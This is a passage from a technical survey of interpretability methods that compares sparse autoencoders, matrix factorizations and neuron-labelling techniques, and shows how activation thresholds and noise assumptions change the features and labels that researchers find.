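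Hindupur and colleagues tested both assumptions on artificial data where each concept was a cluster of points. In two dimensions, a straight line could separate some clusters from the rest, but not those near the origin. They scored latents by F1, which combines the share of a latent's firings that fall on the concept with the share of the concept's points on which it fires. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a separable cluster and at most 0.5 on an inseparable one. A latent that fires on the right cluster and two others of equal size would score 0.5, and these SAEs did give similar codes to three of the clusters. TopK latents scored rather poorly on both kinds of cluster. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with 16,384 known features, also reports F1 and counts any value above zero as firing.

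The second test used five clusters of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when *k* was larger than the cluster's dimension, so a *k* chosen to fit the smallest cluster was too small for the largest. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents on the larger clusters and reached 80% on nearly all of them in most settings.

Hindupur and colleagues built an SAE called SpaDE to show that a different assumption changes what an SAE finds. Its scores depend on the distance between the input and a set of learned reference points, and its permitted set contains the lists of nonnegative numbers that sum to 1. These lists can have any number of nonzero entries, so SpaDE can use few latents for one concept and many for another. Its best latents got a perfect score of 1 on both kinds of cluster, and on parts of speech in small language models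 the researchers had trained on an artificial grammar. For the image network DINOv2, SpaDE had the best latents on all ten classes of photograph and a perfect score on a few, including French horns and gas pumps.

SpaDE's designers built it for the two properties they were testing, so its success is less surprising than ReLU's failure. SpaDE also assumes that concepts are separated by distance, and it can split one concept among several latents. The tests used mutually exclusive concepts, such as noun and verb, whereas superposition involves features that add together on the same input, such as "is written in French" and "mentions a dog". Clusters represent such features poorly. The experiments do establish that two SAEs with similar reconstruction can miss different concepts. A concept missing from an SAE's latents may therefore still be present in the network, for instance as a curved feature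 that no single direction captures.

### Too few or too many active latents

Every type of cut requires researchers to choose how many latents stay active, a number called L0. They have usually treated it as a matter of preference between simpler descriptions (lower L0) and better reconstructions (higher L0). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0 has a correct value and that setting it too low or too high corrupts the latents.

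Their smallest test has five orthogonal features, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature tends to occur with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each included some of the first feature's direction, even though training had started from the correct solution. When the first feature instead tended to be absent while the others were present, those latents included a negative component of that direction. The latents did not mix features when the features were uncorrelated.

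In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 11 again learned every feature. With an L0 of 18, many latents were correct, but others were mixtures of features. With an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong to some degree. These latents still had a lower squared error (2.73) than the true directions did under the same limit (4.88), so training to reduce that error led away from the true directions.

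A case with two features shows why. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 40%, always at strength 1, and only one latent may be on at a time. If the latent points along feature 1, it reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses feature 2 in the second, for an average error of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If it instead points along 0.6 of feature 1 plus 0.4 of feature 2, rescaled to length 1, the error rises to 0.31 when feature 1 is alone but falls to 0.08 when both are present, for an average of about 0.15. The blended latent has a lower average error because it can represent both features when they occur together.

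Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that, for simplified SAEs without biases, the correct directions are not a local optimum if some inputs have more than *k* active features. The proof requires only that features sometimes occur together, but in the experiments, latents mixed features only when the features were correlated. The biases probably explain the difference. A decoder bias can supply the average contribution of the features that the active latents leave out. Absorbing another feature into a latent then improves reconstruction only if that feature is correlated with the latent's own.

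This result undermines the usual way of ranking SAEs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the lower curve. When L0 is below its true value, an SAE with corrupted features would rank above one with perfect features. The case for JumpReLU over TopK and Gated SAEs rests largely on such plots, although human and automated raters found the latents of all three about equally interpretable.

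For a language model nobody knows the true L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect sign. If many latents have absorbed some of the same feature, their directions become more alike. Two latents that contain amounts γ₁ and γ₂ of a shared feature, and are otherwise at right angles, have a cosine similarity of γ₁γ₂. Their measure, c_dec, is the average size of the cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions:

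c_dec = average over i < j of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|.

In the toy data, c_dec was lowest at the true L0. They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b at many values of L0. c_dec rose sharply once L0 dropped below about 200. Classifiers limited to a few latents, tested on more than 100 tasks, also did best at an L0 of about 200. Most of the public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100.

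They recommend choosing L0 by training SAEs at a range of values, finding the bend just before c_dec rises sharply, and checking the choice on labelled tasks where these exist. If L0 changes during training, it should start high. In the toy data, an SAE whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 learned the right features, but one whose L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 never fully learned them.

The measure is better for ruling out L0 values that are far too low than for finding the best one, since in one Gemma layer the curve was almost flat over a wide range. There may also be no single best value. At an L0 of 750, some of Gemma's latents seemed to become cleaner and others more mixed, which suggests that a shared threshold was too low for some and too high for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a threshold for each latent, degraded less at high L0. A correct L0 also seems to be necessary but not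 sufficient, since *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* set L0 correctly and still recovered almost nothing in most cases.

### Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization

Another continuous method is closer in form to Boolean factorization. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, collect the activations of a language model's neurons in a table A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximate it by an ordinary matrix product:

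A ≈ ZY.

Each column of Z is a feature, written as a weighted group of neurons. Each column of Y lists how strongly every feature contributes to one token. Z corresponds to the Boolean pattern table and Y to the usage table. Entries of Y can't be negative, so features can only be added, but entries of Z can have either sign. Ordinary nonnegative factorization forbids negative numbers in both, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as unsuitable for activations that can be negative.

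*A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) explains that other methods solve the same equation under different restrictions. Principal component analysis requires the features to be at right angles to each other. K-means clustering allows each input exactly one feature, at strength 1.

Shafran and colleagues start from random numbers and update Z and Y in turn to reduce the squared error. The method solves for the coefficients in Y directly, so it needs no encoder. In each feature, they keep only a set percentage of the neurons, those with the largest weights, and set the others to zero. Unlike TopK, which limits how many features an input may use, this rule limits the number of neurons in each feature.

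They tested whether the features affect what a model writes by giving Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B the opening "I think that" and amplifying one feature at a time, at seven strengths and with either sign. GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations for fluency and for how well they expressed the feature's concept, and they kept the best result for each feature. The factorization beat SAEs at every layer they tested. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, which finds a direction by subtracting the average activations on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about a chosen concept. The factorization did about as well as publicly available SAEs on the easier task of telling sentences about a concept from neutral ones.

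These comparisons are small. The factorizations had at most 400 features, and the steering test used 100, along with 100 randomly chosen latents from the public SAEs. Shafran and colleagues also trained SAEs on the same data as the factorization, but they had trouble making them sparse and expect that more tuning would improve them. The results therefore favour the factorization when both the data and the number of features are small, but provide little evidence about SAEs at their usual size.

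Shafran and colleagues also binarized Z, marking the neurons with the largest weights in each feature, and counted how many of these neurons each pair of features shared. The seven features for days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each also had some of its own, so they form seven overlapping tiles. Amplifying the core in GPT-2 Large raised the model's scores for all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the other days' scores in 40 of 42 cases. Binarizing after a continuous factorization therefore picked out groups of neurons with distinct effects on the output.

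### Boolean and continuous methods compared

Suppose that in the previous section's dog-and-car example, before binarization, a dog adds 1 to neurons A and B, and a car adds 1 to B and C. The activations are (1,1,0) for the dog, (0,1,1) for the car and (1,2,1) for both. The activations for both are the sum of the other two, so an additive method needs two features. Binarizing at zero turns the 2 into a 1 and gives the earlier table, which needs three features under addition but only two under OR. OR can therefore be the better way to combine features after binarization, even if the network itself adds them.

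That holds only if features never cancel. If a car instead subtracts 1 from neuron B, the three rows become (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (0,−1,1). Two features still account for all three rows by addition. After binarization, the rows are (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (0,0,1). Two tiles can't reproduce these, so an exact Boolean factorization needs a third pattern that corresponds to no feature.

| Method | How features combine | What it keeps | What it assumes |
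|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean factorization | OR | Which tiles each input uses and which neurons each tile contains | Features never cancel, and overlaps add nothing |
| ReLU, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs | Sum | Which latents are on, how strongly, and a direction for each | Few features are active at once, and a flat border separates each from the rest |
| TopK SAE | Sum | The same, for the *k* highest scores | Features differ in direction, and every input needs the same number of latents |
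| Semi-nonnegative factorization | Sum | The strength of every feature on every input, and signed weights for the main neurons | Features are only ever added, and each involves few neurons |

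## What changes when the threshold moves?

The activations behind the dog-and-car table were (1,1,0) for the dog, (1,2,1) for the photograph with both, and (0,1,1) for the car. A threshold of 0.5 gives the binary table with one tile for dogs and one for cars. A threshold of 1.5 leaves only one active cell, neuron B on the photograph with both. A researcher who used that threshold would report a single pattern meaning "dog and car together". The network has no separate feature for that combination, and the report would omit the two features it does have.

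Moving the threshold can also split one feature into several patterns. Suppose three neurons respond to the amount of grass in a photograph, with weights of 1, 2 and 3.

| Amount of grass | Activations (A, B, C) | Above 0.5 | Above 2.5 | Above 3.5 | Above neuron's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6 | 1 1 1 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 |
| 3 | 3, 6, 9 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 0 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
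| Tiles needed | | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary factorization needs only one factor here because every row is a multiple of (1,2,3). But as a single threshold rises from 0.5 to 8, the number of tiles needed for an exact Boolean factorization goes from 1 to 2 to 3, then back to 1, up to 2 and finally to 1. The single tile at 3.5 also differs from the one at 0.5 because it leaves out neuron A and the photograph with the least grass.

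The feature breaks up because the same threshold corresponds to a different amount of grass for each neuron. If *s* is the amount of grass and *w* is a neuron's weight, the neuron outputs *sw*, which exceeds a threshold *t* when *s* > *t*/*w*. At *t* = 2.5, neuron A needs more than 2.5 units of grass, B needs more than 1.25 and C needs more than 0.83.

Setting each neuron's threshold to its own mean output fixes this. The mean output is *w* times the average amount of grass, so the weight cancels, and all three neurons switch on at the same amount of grass. Medians and percentiles also work, because multiplying by a positive weight doesn't change the order of the photographs.

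But the repair works only when one feature drives all the neurons. In the dog-and-car example, neuron B has a mean of 4/3, so the mean rule switches it on only for the photograph with both a dog and a car. The rows become (1,0,0), (1,1,1) and (0,0,1), which need three tiles, including one for the combination of dog and car. A fixed threshold of 0.5 gives the right number of tiles in both examples, but only because none of these invented neurons fires without its feature. If a neuron also fired weakly when its feature was absent, a threshold low enough to keep every true activation could count those weak firings too.

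### The statistics of splitting a variable

Psychologists often split people into "high" and "low" groups on a measured trait. *The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983) calculates how such a split affects the correlation between two normally distributed variables, X and Y. If their correlation is ρ, splitting X at its mean, which for a normal variable is also its median, reduces the correlation to about 0.80ρ.

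If X and Y are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, Y can be written as ρX plus independent noise. Splitting X at 0 gives a variable D that is +1 when X is above 0 and −1 when it is below. The correlation between D and X is the average of |X|, which is √(2/π), or about 0.798. The noise is unrelated to D, so the correlation between D and Y is 0.798ρ. D therefore explains only 64% as much of the variance in Y as X does. For ρ = 0.3 and a sample of 80, Cohen calculated that the split reduces statistical power as much as discarding 30 cases would.

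Cutting away from the mean costs more. The general factor is

h/√(p(1 − p)),

where *p* is the share of cases above the cut and *h* is the height of the normal curve there. It falls to 0.66 one standard deviation from the mean and to 0.52 at one and a half. For the top 0.5%, the usual cut for labelling neurons in image networks, the formula gives 0.21. A correlation of 0.8 between a neuron and some property of the input would then shrink to about 0.16.

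When researchers split both variables at the median, the correlation becomes

(2/π) · arcsin ρ,

a formula that MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (2002), take from earlier work on test scores. It has a geometric explanation. Two normal variables with correlation ρ behave like the positions of a random point along two directions whose angle θ has cosine ρ. The positions have opposite signs for a share θ/π of points. The correlation between the signs is the share that agree minus the share that disagree, which is 1 − 2θ/π, and this equals (2/π) · arcsin ρ.

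For two variables split at the median, Cohen multiplied the original correlation ρ by 0.798 twice, giving 0.637ρ. This is close for weak correlations but too low for strong ones. At ρ = 0.9 it gives 0.57, while the exact answer is 0.71, and two identical variables remain perfectly correlated after identical splits. Splitting therefore weakens moderate correlations proportionally more than very strong ones, so binarizing activations preserves the correlations between near-duplicate neurons better than those between more loosely related ones.

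Small samples can make the loss much larger. MacCallum and colleagues drew 50 cases from a population with a correlation of 0.40. The sample correlation was 0.30 and statistically significant. It fell to 0.21 when they split X and to 0.06 when they split both variables, and neither was significant. The formula predicts about 0.19 for the double split, so some of that drop was due to chance.

A split can also create a spurious effect. In another example from MacCallum and colleagues, Y had a correlation of 0.70 with one predictor and 0.35 with a second, and the predictors had a correlation of 0.50 with each other. Regression gave the second predictor a weight of zero, because it added no information about Y beyond what the first provided. After median splits on both predictors, the second had a statistically significant effect.

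This happens because "high" on the first predictor covers a wide range of values. Within that group, cases that are also high on the second predictor tend to be higher on the first, and so higher on Y. If the whole population had these correlations, the formulas above would give the second predictor a standardized weight of about 0.10 after both splits. Splitting only the first predictor would give it a weight of 0.15, and splitting only the second would leave it at zero, so the false effect comes from losing information about the real predictor.

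The same could happen in the rules that Fischer and colleagues extract between layers. A neuron that merely tends to fire alongside the one that matters can improve predictions once both activations are binary, and so be included in a rule.

These figures assume normal variables, but a ReLU neuron's output is usually far from normal, with many exact zeros and a long tail. Cohen notes that with some distributions a split can even raise a correlation, and gives step functions as an example. If Y depends only on whether X exceeds some value, splitting X at that value makes the relationship perfect. MacCallum and colleagues accept a split only if the discarded detail is essentially error or if some other benefit outweighs the loss. For a neuron, the first condition would mean that differences in activation strength above the threshold carry no information.

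### How the threshold enters a neuron's label

Network Dissection labels a neuron with the concept that overlaps most with its strongest activations, measured by intersection over union. In a convolutional network, each neuron produces a grid of activations for an image, one for each region. According to *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020), the method stretches this grid to the size of the image so that every pixel has an activation. It then marks the pixels with the top 0.5% of the neuron's activations across all images and compares them with the pixels that human annotators marked as showing each concept, such as "water".

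Mu and Andreas extended this to logical formulas. Their search repeatedly extends each of the ten best formulas by one concept, using AND, OR or NOT, and keeps the ten best results. In the last convolutional layer of the image network ResNet-18, the average overlap rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Network Dissection had labelled one neuron "bullring", but the longer formula included volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts and excluded football fields. For a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, they counted a neuron as firing whenever its activation was above zero, so the same paper uses two very different definitions of firing.

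The size of the marked area limits which labels can score highest. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pixels, a neuron is most active on the 10 that show dogs, less active on the 90 that show other animals, and inactive on the rest. If the threshold marks the top 1%, "dog" has an overlap of 1 and "animal" has 0.1. If it marks the top 10%, "dog" has 0.1 and "animal" has 1. The best label changes even though the neuron's activations are the same, and each label correctly describes the pixels marked at its threshold.

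### Labels across the activation range

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* replaces the single threshold with five ranges, which it finds by k-means clustering of each neuron's nonzero activations. It then searches separately for the best formula of up to three concepts in each range. The table below gives its results for ResNet18, whose activations pass through ReLU, and for a layer of DenseNet161 without ReLU. A "default" label is one like "black OR blue OR grey". The method also assigned such labels at every range in untrained networks.

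| Activation range | Average overlap, ResNet18 | Default labels, ResNet18 | Default labels, DenseNet161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% | 5% |

In ResNet18, the lowest activation range has the highest overlap but the least informative labels. Activations in this range cover a large part of most pictures, as do common colours, so the two overlap whatever the neuron does. A researcher who chose the threshold with the highest overlap would therefore get default labels. In DenseNet161, default labels are most common in the middle range, which contains the activations near zero.

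Above these ranges, many ResNet18 neurons show what the paper calls progressive specialization. Weaker activations correspond to general things such as buildings or sky, and stronger ones to particular objects. One neuron responds to streets throughout, in more specific settings as its activation rises. Another responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different strengths. A high threshold would hide the unrelated concepts and make this neuron seem to have only one.

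Estimates of how many neurons are polysemantic also change with the threshold. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons at the usual threshold and judged 31% polysemantic. When the later paper required the labels for all five ranges to be related, the figure rose to about 85%. Some increase was inevitable, since there are more chances for disagreement among five labels than within one, and both figures rest on subjective judgement. Still, the 31% covers only the top 0.5% of activations, so it doesn't describe the neurons as a whole.

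The paper also repeated the ordinary search on 100 neurons while widening the marked share from 0.5% to 50% in six steps, first from the top and then from the bottom. Colours replaced objects in this sweep. The paper concludes that the results can't be fully explained by larger marked areas favouring larger concepts, as in the dog-and-animal example. Colours and objects have similar average areas but moved in opposite directions, and equal shares taken from the top and the bottom gave different mixes of labels.

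That argument makes a pure size effect unlikely, but neurons may still not recognize colours at low activations. The untrained networks got colour labels too, so a colour label at the bottom of the range may mean only that the search found no better match. The evidence that neurons respond to different concepts at different activation strengths is stronger in the upper ranges, where default labels are rare.

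Having several ranges matters more than where they begin and end. With 10 or 15 clusters instead of five, many labels repeated across ranges, fewer than about 30% were new, and the scores were slightly lower. The paper uses clustering rather than fixed percentiles because a percentile boundary can split one concept's activations and leave neither half with a good label.

### Explaining strength instead of choosing a threshold

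In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) object to binarizing a neuron's activations at all because, they argue, it loses information. They instead predict how strongly a neuron will fire from a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 1 × pet.

To make their case, they first measured how much the strongest activations matter. They set each neuron (a whole channel of the grid) in ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded how much this changed the network's accuracy and loss on every test image. They then sorted the images by how strongly the neuron had fired and added up the sizes of the changes. On average, the 0.2% of images with the strongest activations accounted for only 1.5% of a neuron's total effect, the top 10% for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

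Strong activations matter more per image, with those in the top 0.2% mattering about eight times as much as the average, but there are very few of them. The total adds up absolute sizes, so helpful and harmful changes don't cancel out. It therefore measures how widely a neuron's influence spreads, which is not quite the same as how much of that influence is useful.

Oikarinen and Weng build an explanation by first estimating the probability that each concept is present in each image, using human labels or a model that matches images with text. They then narrow down the concepts with a regression that favours few nonzero weights. From those that remain, they add one concept at a time, up to ten, and stop when another would hardly improve the prediction of the neuron's activation. One neuron fires strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals. A high threshold would keep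 only the snow and skiing, whereas a weighted sum can also include the animals.

Simulation tests an explanation by having a separate model predict the neuron's activation on new images from the explanation alone, then scoring the correlation between predicted and actual activations. This removes the threshold on the neuron, but the concepts themselves remain nearly yes-or-no, because the probability that a dog is present doesn't measure how large or prominent the dog is. A logical formula can also express "dog but only outdoors", which a weighted sum can't unless that combination is itself one of the concepts.

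### Separating search errors from threshold effects

A neuron's label may change with the threshold because of search error, even when the best label stays the same. A search that keeps only a few formulas at each step can discard a partial formula that would have grown into the best one. La Rosa and Gilpin avoided this error with a search that provably finds the best formula. It computes an upper limit on the overlap that any extension of a partial formula could reach, and drops the partial formula only if that limit is below an overlap that another candidate is already guaranteed to reach.

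With the usual top 0.5% of activations and a dataset in which concepts overlap, the older search missed the best formula for 9% of neurons in ResNet18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet161. With a wider range of high activations, it missed the best formula for more than 30% of neurons in DenseNet161. That figure is rough because the test used only 50 neurons, but the problem occurs at more than one threshold.

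The differences in overlap were small. Among DenseNet161 neurons for which the two searches disagreed, the average rose from 0.039 to 0.041, crossing the 0.04 cutoff below which Network Dissection treats a neuron as uninterpretable. For one neuron, the best formula changed from "(table OR sink) AND white" to "(white AND table) OR sink", which no longer requires the sink to be white, but the overlap rose only from 0.036 to 0.040. When formulas with different meanings score almost equally, a slight change in threshold could probably also change which one scores higher.

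Sometimes different formulas have exactly the same score. The older search described one neuron as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This label suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset contained no pictures of them to support that. An exact search is guaranteed to find the best formula for a given set of marked pixels, but the researcher still has to decide which pixels to mark.

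### How specific is a weak activation?

An SAE latent can represent exactly one feature and still be unreliable when it fires weakly. Suppose a feature is present on 1% of tokens. The latent's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, around a mean of 4 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Specificity here means the share of the latent's firings that occur on tokens where the feature is present.

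| Fires when score exceeds | Specificity | Share of the feature's occurrences caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 99.9% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 30% | 98% | 0.46 |
| 3 | 86% | 84% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 99% | 50% | 0.67 |

Specificity is low at low thresholds because tokens without the feature are 99 times as common, so even if only a small share of them pass the threshold, they outnumber the tokens with it. Low specificity among weak activations is therefore not evidence that the latent is polysemantic. A latent that also responds weakly to a second feature would show the same drop in specificity. To distinguish the two cases, one can check whether the weak activations have something in common.

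The last column combines the other two into F1, the score that Hindupur and colleagues and *SynthSAEBench* used for SAE latents. F1 for a single latent ranges from 0.11 to 0.85 as the threshold moves. An SAE with badly placed thresholds could score poorly even if its latents point in the right directions.

People also find weaker activations harder to interpret. Oikarinen and Weng cite a study by Zimmermann and colleagues in which people could often understand a neuron's highest activations, but this quickly became difficult as the range widened to include weaker ones.

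Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, looked directly at how strongly latents respond to different concepts. They took the 80 units with the highest average activation for each concept and measured how much these sets overlapped. With four parts of speech as the concepts, the four sets shared about 38% of their units in the language model Gemma-2-2B and about 18% in an SAE with about 16,000 latents.

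This count treats a unit as either shared or not. Plots of the full range of activations on news stories showed that some shared latents responded almost equally strongly to world, sports, business and science stories, while others responded with clearly different strengths. Any single threshold hides that difference. If a latent outputs about 2 on sports and 8 on business, a threshold of 1 makes it look polysemantic, and a threshold of 5 makes it look like a business detector.

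Their alternative score compares the whole distributions. For *k* concepts, it is

√[(H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)) / log₂ *k*],

where fᵢ is the distribution of the unit's activations on concept *i*, M is the average of those distributions, and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The score is 0 if the unit responds identically to every concept and 1 if the distributions never overlap. On news stories the average was 0.37 for Gemma's own units, 0.65 for the SAE with 16,000 latents and 0.71 for one with 65,000. All five datasets showed the same order.

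Fereidouni and colleagues suggest that a unit with well-separated responses to several concepts may still count as monosemantic. That is a loose use of the word, since the unit responds to several kinds of input, and only someone who knows the exact strength of its response can tell them apart. The score also gives a unit a perfect 1 if all its activations come from one concept, which may inflate SAEs' scores because many latents fire rarely. But it avoids the threshold, and their experiments on removing concepts suggest that activation strength carries useful information. Reducing activations according to how typical their strength was of the unwanted concept worked better on SAE latents than on Gemma's own units in 38 of 40 comparisons, while switching the relevant units off completely worked better on SAE latents in only 19 of 40.

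### Scores that binarize the latent again

Many tests of SAE labels treat a latent as either firing or not, so they need a rule for what counts as firing. In a detection test, a language model reads a latent's description and some texts, then judges which texts the latent fires on. In a fuzzing test, some words in the texts are highlighted, and the model judges whether they are the ones the latent fires on. For the latent in the table above, a perfect description of its feature would fit 99% of the firings above 4 but only 6% of those above 1. A test that drew its examples mainly from strong activations would therefore give the description a much better score. Simulation tests avoid this problem by having the model predict how strongly the latent fires.

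The Tversky Monosemanticity Score, which Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, introduced, needs no descriptions or human labels. It works as follows:

1. Count a latent as on for an image if its value exceeds its own mean over the training data, so that each image becomes a set of active latents.
2. Collect the images on which a given latent is on, and draw up to 1,000 pairs of them.
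3. For each pair, divide the number of latents that are on in both images by the number that are on in either.
4. Average these ratios. A high average means that the latent fires on images that resemble each other in their other latents too.

The reasoning is that a latent for bird wings should usually fire together with latents for beaks and feathers, while a polysemantic latent should fire with latents that are unrelated to one another. This works better for objects in photographs than for properties that can occur anywhere. A latent that responded only to the colour red would be monosemantic but could still score low, because red things have little else in common.

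Raising the threshold can raise or lower the score, depending on which latents it removes. If two images have four active latents each and share two, their ratio of shared latents to all distinct active latents is 2/6, or 0.33. The ratio rises to 2/4, or 0.5, if higher thresholds remove one unshared latent from each image, but falls to 1/5, or 0.2, if they remove one shared latent from both.

Using a latent's mean activation as its threshold affects rare and common latents differently if the mean includes images on which the latent doesn't fire. A latent that fires on 1% of images with an average strength of 5 then has a threshold of 0.05, which is so close to zero that the discretized value mostly records whether the latent fired at all. A latent that fires on 60% of images at the same average strength has a threshold of 3, which may remove many of its weaker activations.

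Filus and Pokuciński compared their score with an earlier one that uses a separate image model to measure how similar the images are. Across latents, the correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 for SAEs trained on the image network DINOv3, and from 0.22 to 0.90 for SAEs trained on the image-and-text network CLIP. SAEs with higher average scores tended to lose more accuracy on an image class when the researchers deleted the few latents most important for it. SAEs that allowed fewer active latents often had both higher scores and larger drops in accuracy, so the limit on active latents may explain part of that relationship.

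The average stayed at 0.084 whether they sampled 50 pairs or 5,000. They used only the mean as a threshold and left more advanced binarization to future work. Their test therefore covers sampling error, which was always likely to be small, but not the effect of changing the threshold that decides which latents are on. Among the methods in this section that depend on an activation threshold, the overlap labels were checked most thoroughly, with the six-step sweep, different numbers of clusters and an exact search at two ranges. Recomputing the Tversky score with thresholds at zero, the median and a high percentile would need no new training, because the latent values already exist.

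## What does each method treat as noise, and how many of its patterns are false?

The dog, car and grass examples contained no noise, so every change in their patterns came from the threshold. Real activations never fit a short list of patterns exactly, and every method treats the mismatch as noise. How a method measures error determines the kind of noise it allows for.

### The noise model in an error measure

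An SAE's squared error corresponds to Gaussian noise of equal size on every neuron. Suppose the activations x equal the reconstruction x̂ plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each neuron. The negative logarithm of the probability of x is then

‖x − x̂‖²/(2σ²) + a constant,

so the reconstruction that makes the activations most probable is the one with the smallest squared error. Under this model an error of 2 on one neuron counts as much as errors of 1 on four neurons, whether the first neuron normally varies by 100 or by 0.1.

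The assumption that noise is equal and independent across neurons usually can't hold at two successive layers. The noise's covariance, Σ, is a table of how the noise on each pair of neurons varies together. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) shows that multiplying the activations by a weight matrix W changes this covariance to WΣWᵀ. Noise that starts out equal and independent therefore comes out unequal and correlated, except for special choices of W.

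Standard Boolean factorization minimizes the number of wrong cells, which amounts to assuming that noise flips every cell with the same probability ε, whether the true value is 0 or 1. If E of the N cells are wrong, the table has probability ε^E (1 − ε)^(N−E), and for any ε below ½ this is largest when E is smallest. Liang and Lu (2019), in *Noisy and Incomplete Boolean Matrix Factorization via Expectation Maximization*, make the assumption explicit and estimate ε from the data. Their algorithm fits the factors for a fixed ε, resets ε to the share of cells that the rounded reconstruction gets wrong, and repeats until ε settles. They tested it on 1,000 × 1,000 tables with five tiles of varied size and exactly the kind of noise it assumes, and it rebuilt the noise-free table perfectly in nine cases out of ten at flip probabilities up to 0.3.

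Exact tiling allows only additive noise, meaning false 1s. A 1 outside every tile may be false, but every 0 is treated as true because no tile may cover it. Hyper+, an algorithm that Hess and colleagues list in their paper on PRIMP, allows only destructive noise, meaning false 0s. Its tiles must cover every 1 and may include a limited number of 0s.

### When noise mostly removes ones

Karaev and colleagues argue that most real binary data contain far more destructive noise than additive noise. In a table of where European mammals live, a 0 can mean that a species is absent from an area or that nobody recorded it there, and they expect false sightings to be much rarer than missed ones.

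Minimizing the number of errors works badly on such data. Among the cells that only one tile covers, deleting that tile makes each 1 an error and corrects each 0, so deletion lowers the error count whenever more than half of those cells are 0s. If noise has removed more than half of a true tile's 1s, standard factorization makes fewer errors without the tile.

Their remedy is a description length with a separate code for each type of error. If the tiles cover *c* cells and *e* of these are 0s in the data, listing the exceptions takes about log₂ C(c, e) bits, where C(c, e) is the number of ways to choose *e* cells out of *c*. The code for 1s outside the tiles has the same form. Each error therefore takes fewer bits when its type is more common. For example, the tiles might cover 64,000 cells in a table of 800,000, the size used in their tests. If noise removes half of the 1s in the covered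 cells and adds 1,920 false 1s elsewhere, each missing 1 takes about 2 bits and each false 1 about 10, whereas an error count would weight them equally.

Their algorithm, Nassau, minimizes this cost. Unlike Asso, it replaces earlier tiles that have become redundant. On synthetic tables with 15 planted tiles, both algorithms described the data about as briefly as the planted tiles did while destructive noise was low, and Nassau did better than Asso once noise had removed about 40% of the ones. With half of the ones gone, Nassau reported somewhat more tiles than were planted. Both also tolerated additive noise of up to 60% of the number of ones, which in a table where 8% of cells are ones means flipping only about 5% of the zeros.

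Nassau gave the shortest description for five of ten real datasets. On the mammals dataset, it needed 54.5% of the bits required to describe the table without tiles, compared with 64.6% for Asso. Karaev and colleagues take these results as support for their view that real data contain much destructive noise. The evidence is indirect, because Nassau also searches differently. On a mushroom dataset, giving Nassau the starting points that Asso uses cut its description length from 72.6% to 56.4% of the length without tiles.

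Activation tables have no unrecorded sightings, so if a binarized table contains a false 0, the threshold put it there.

### The threshold decides which noise there is

Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when its feature is absent and 1 when it is present, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.4. The noise stands for everything else that drives the neuron, such as other features that overlap with this one. A true value at distance *d* from the cut lands on the wrong side when the noise pushes it more than *d* towards the cut, which happens with probability

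Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

With a cut at 0.5, silent and active neurons are both 0.5 away from the cut, and each flips with probability Φ(−1.25), or 10.6%. With a cut at 0.8, a silent neuron is 0.8 away and flips with probability Φ(−2), or 2.3%, while an active one is 0.2 away and flips with probability Φ(−0.5), or 30.9%.

If 2% of 100,000 cells are truly active, 2,000 are active and 98,000 are silent. A cut at 0.5 sets about 10,350 of the silent cells and about 1,790 of the active cells to 1, so 85% of the 1s are false.

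| Cut | Silent cells read as 1 | Active cells read as 0 | False ones | False zeros | Share of observed ones that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.6% | 10.6% | 10,350 | 210 | 85% |
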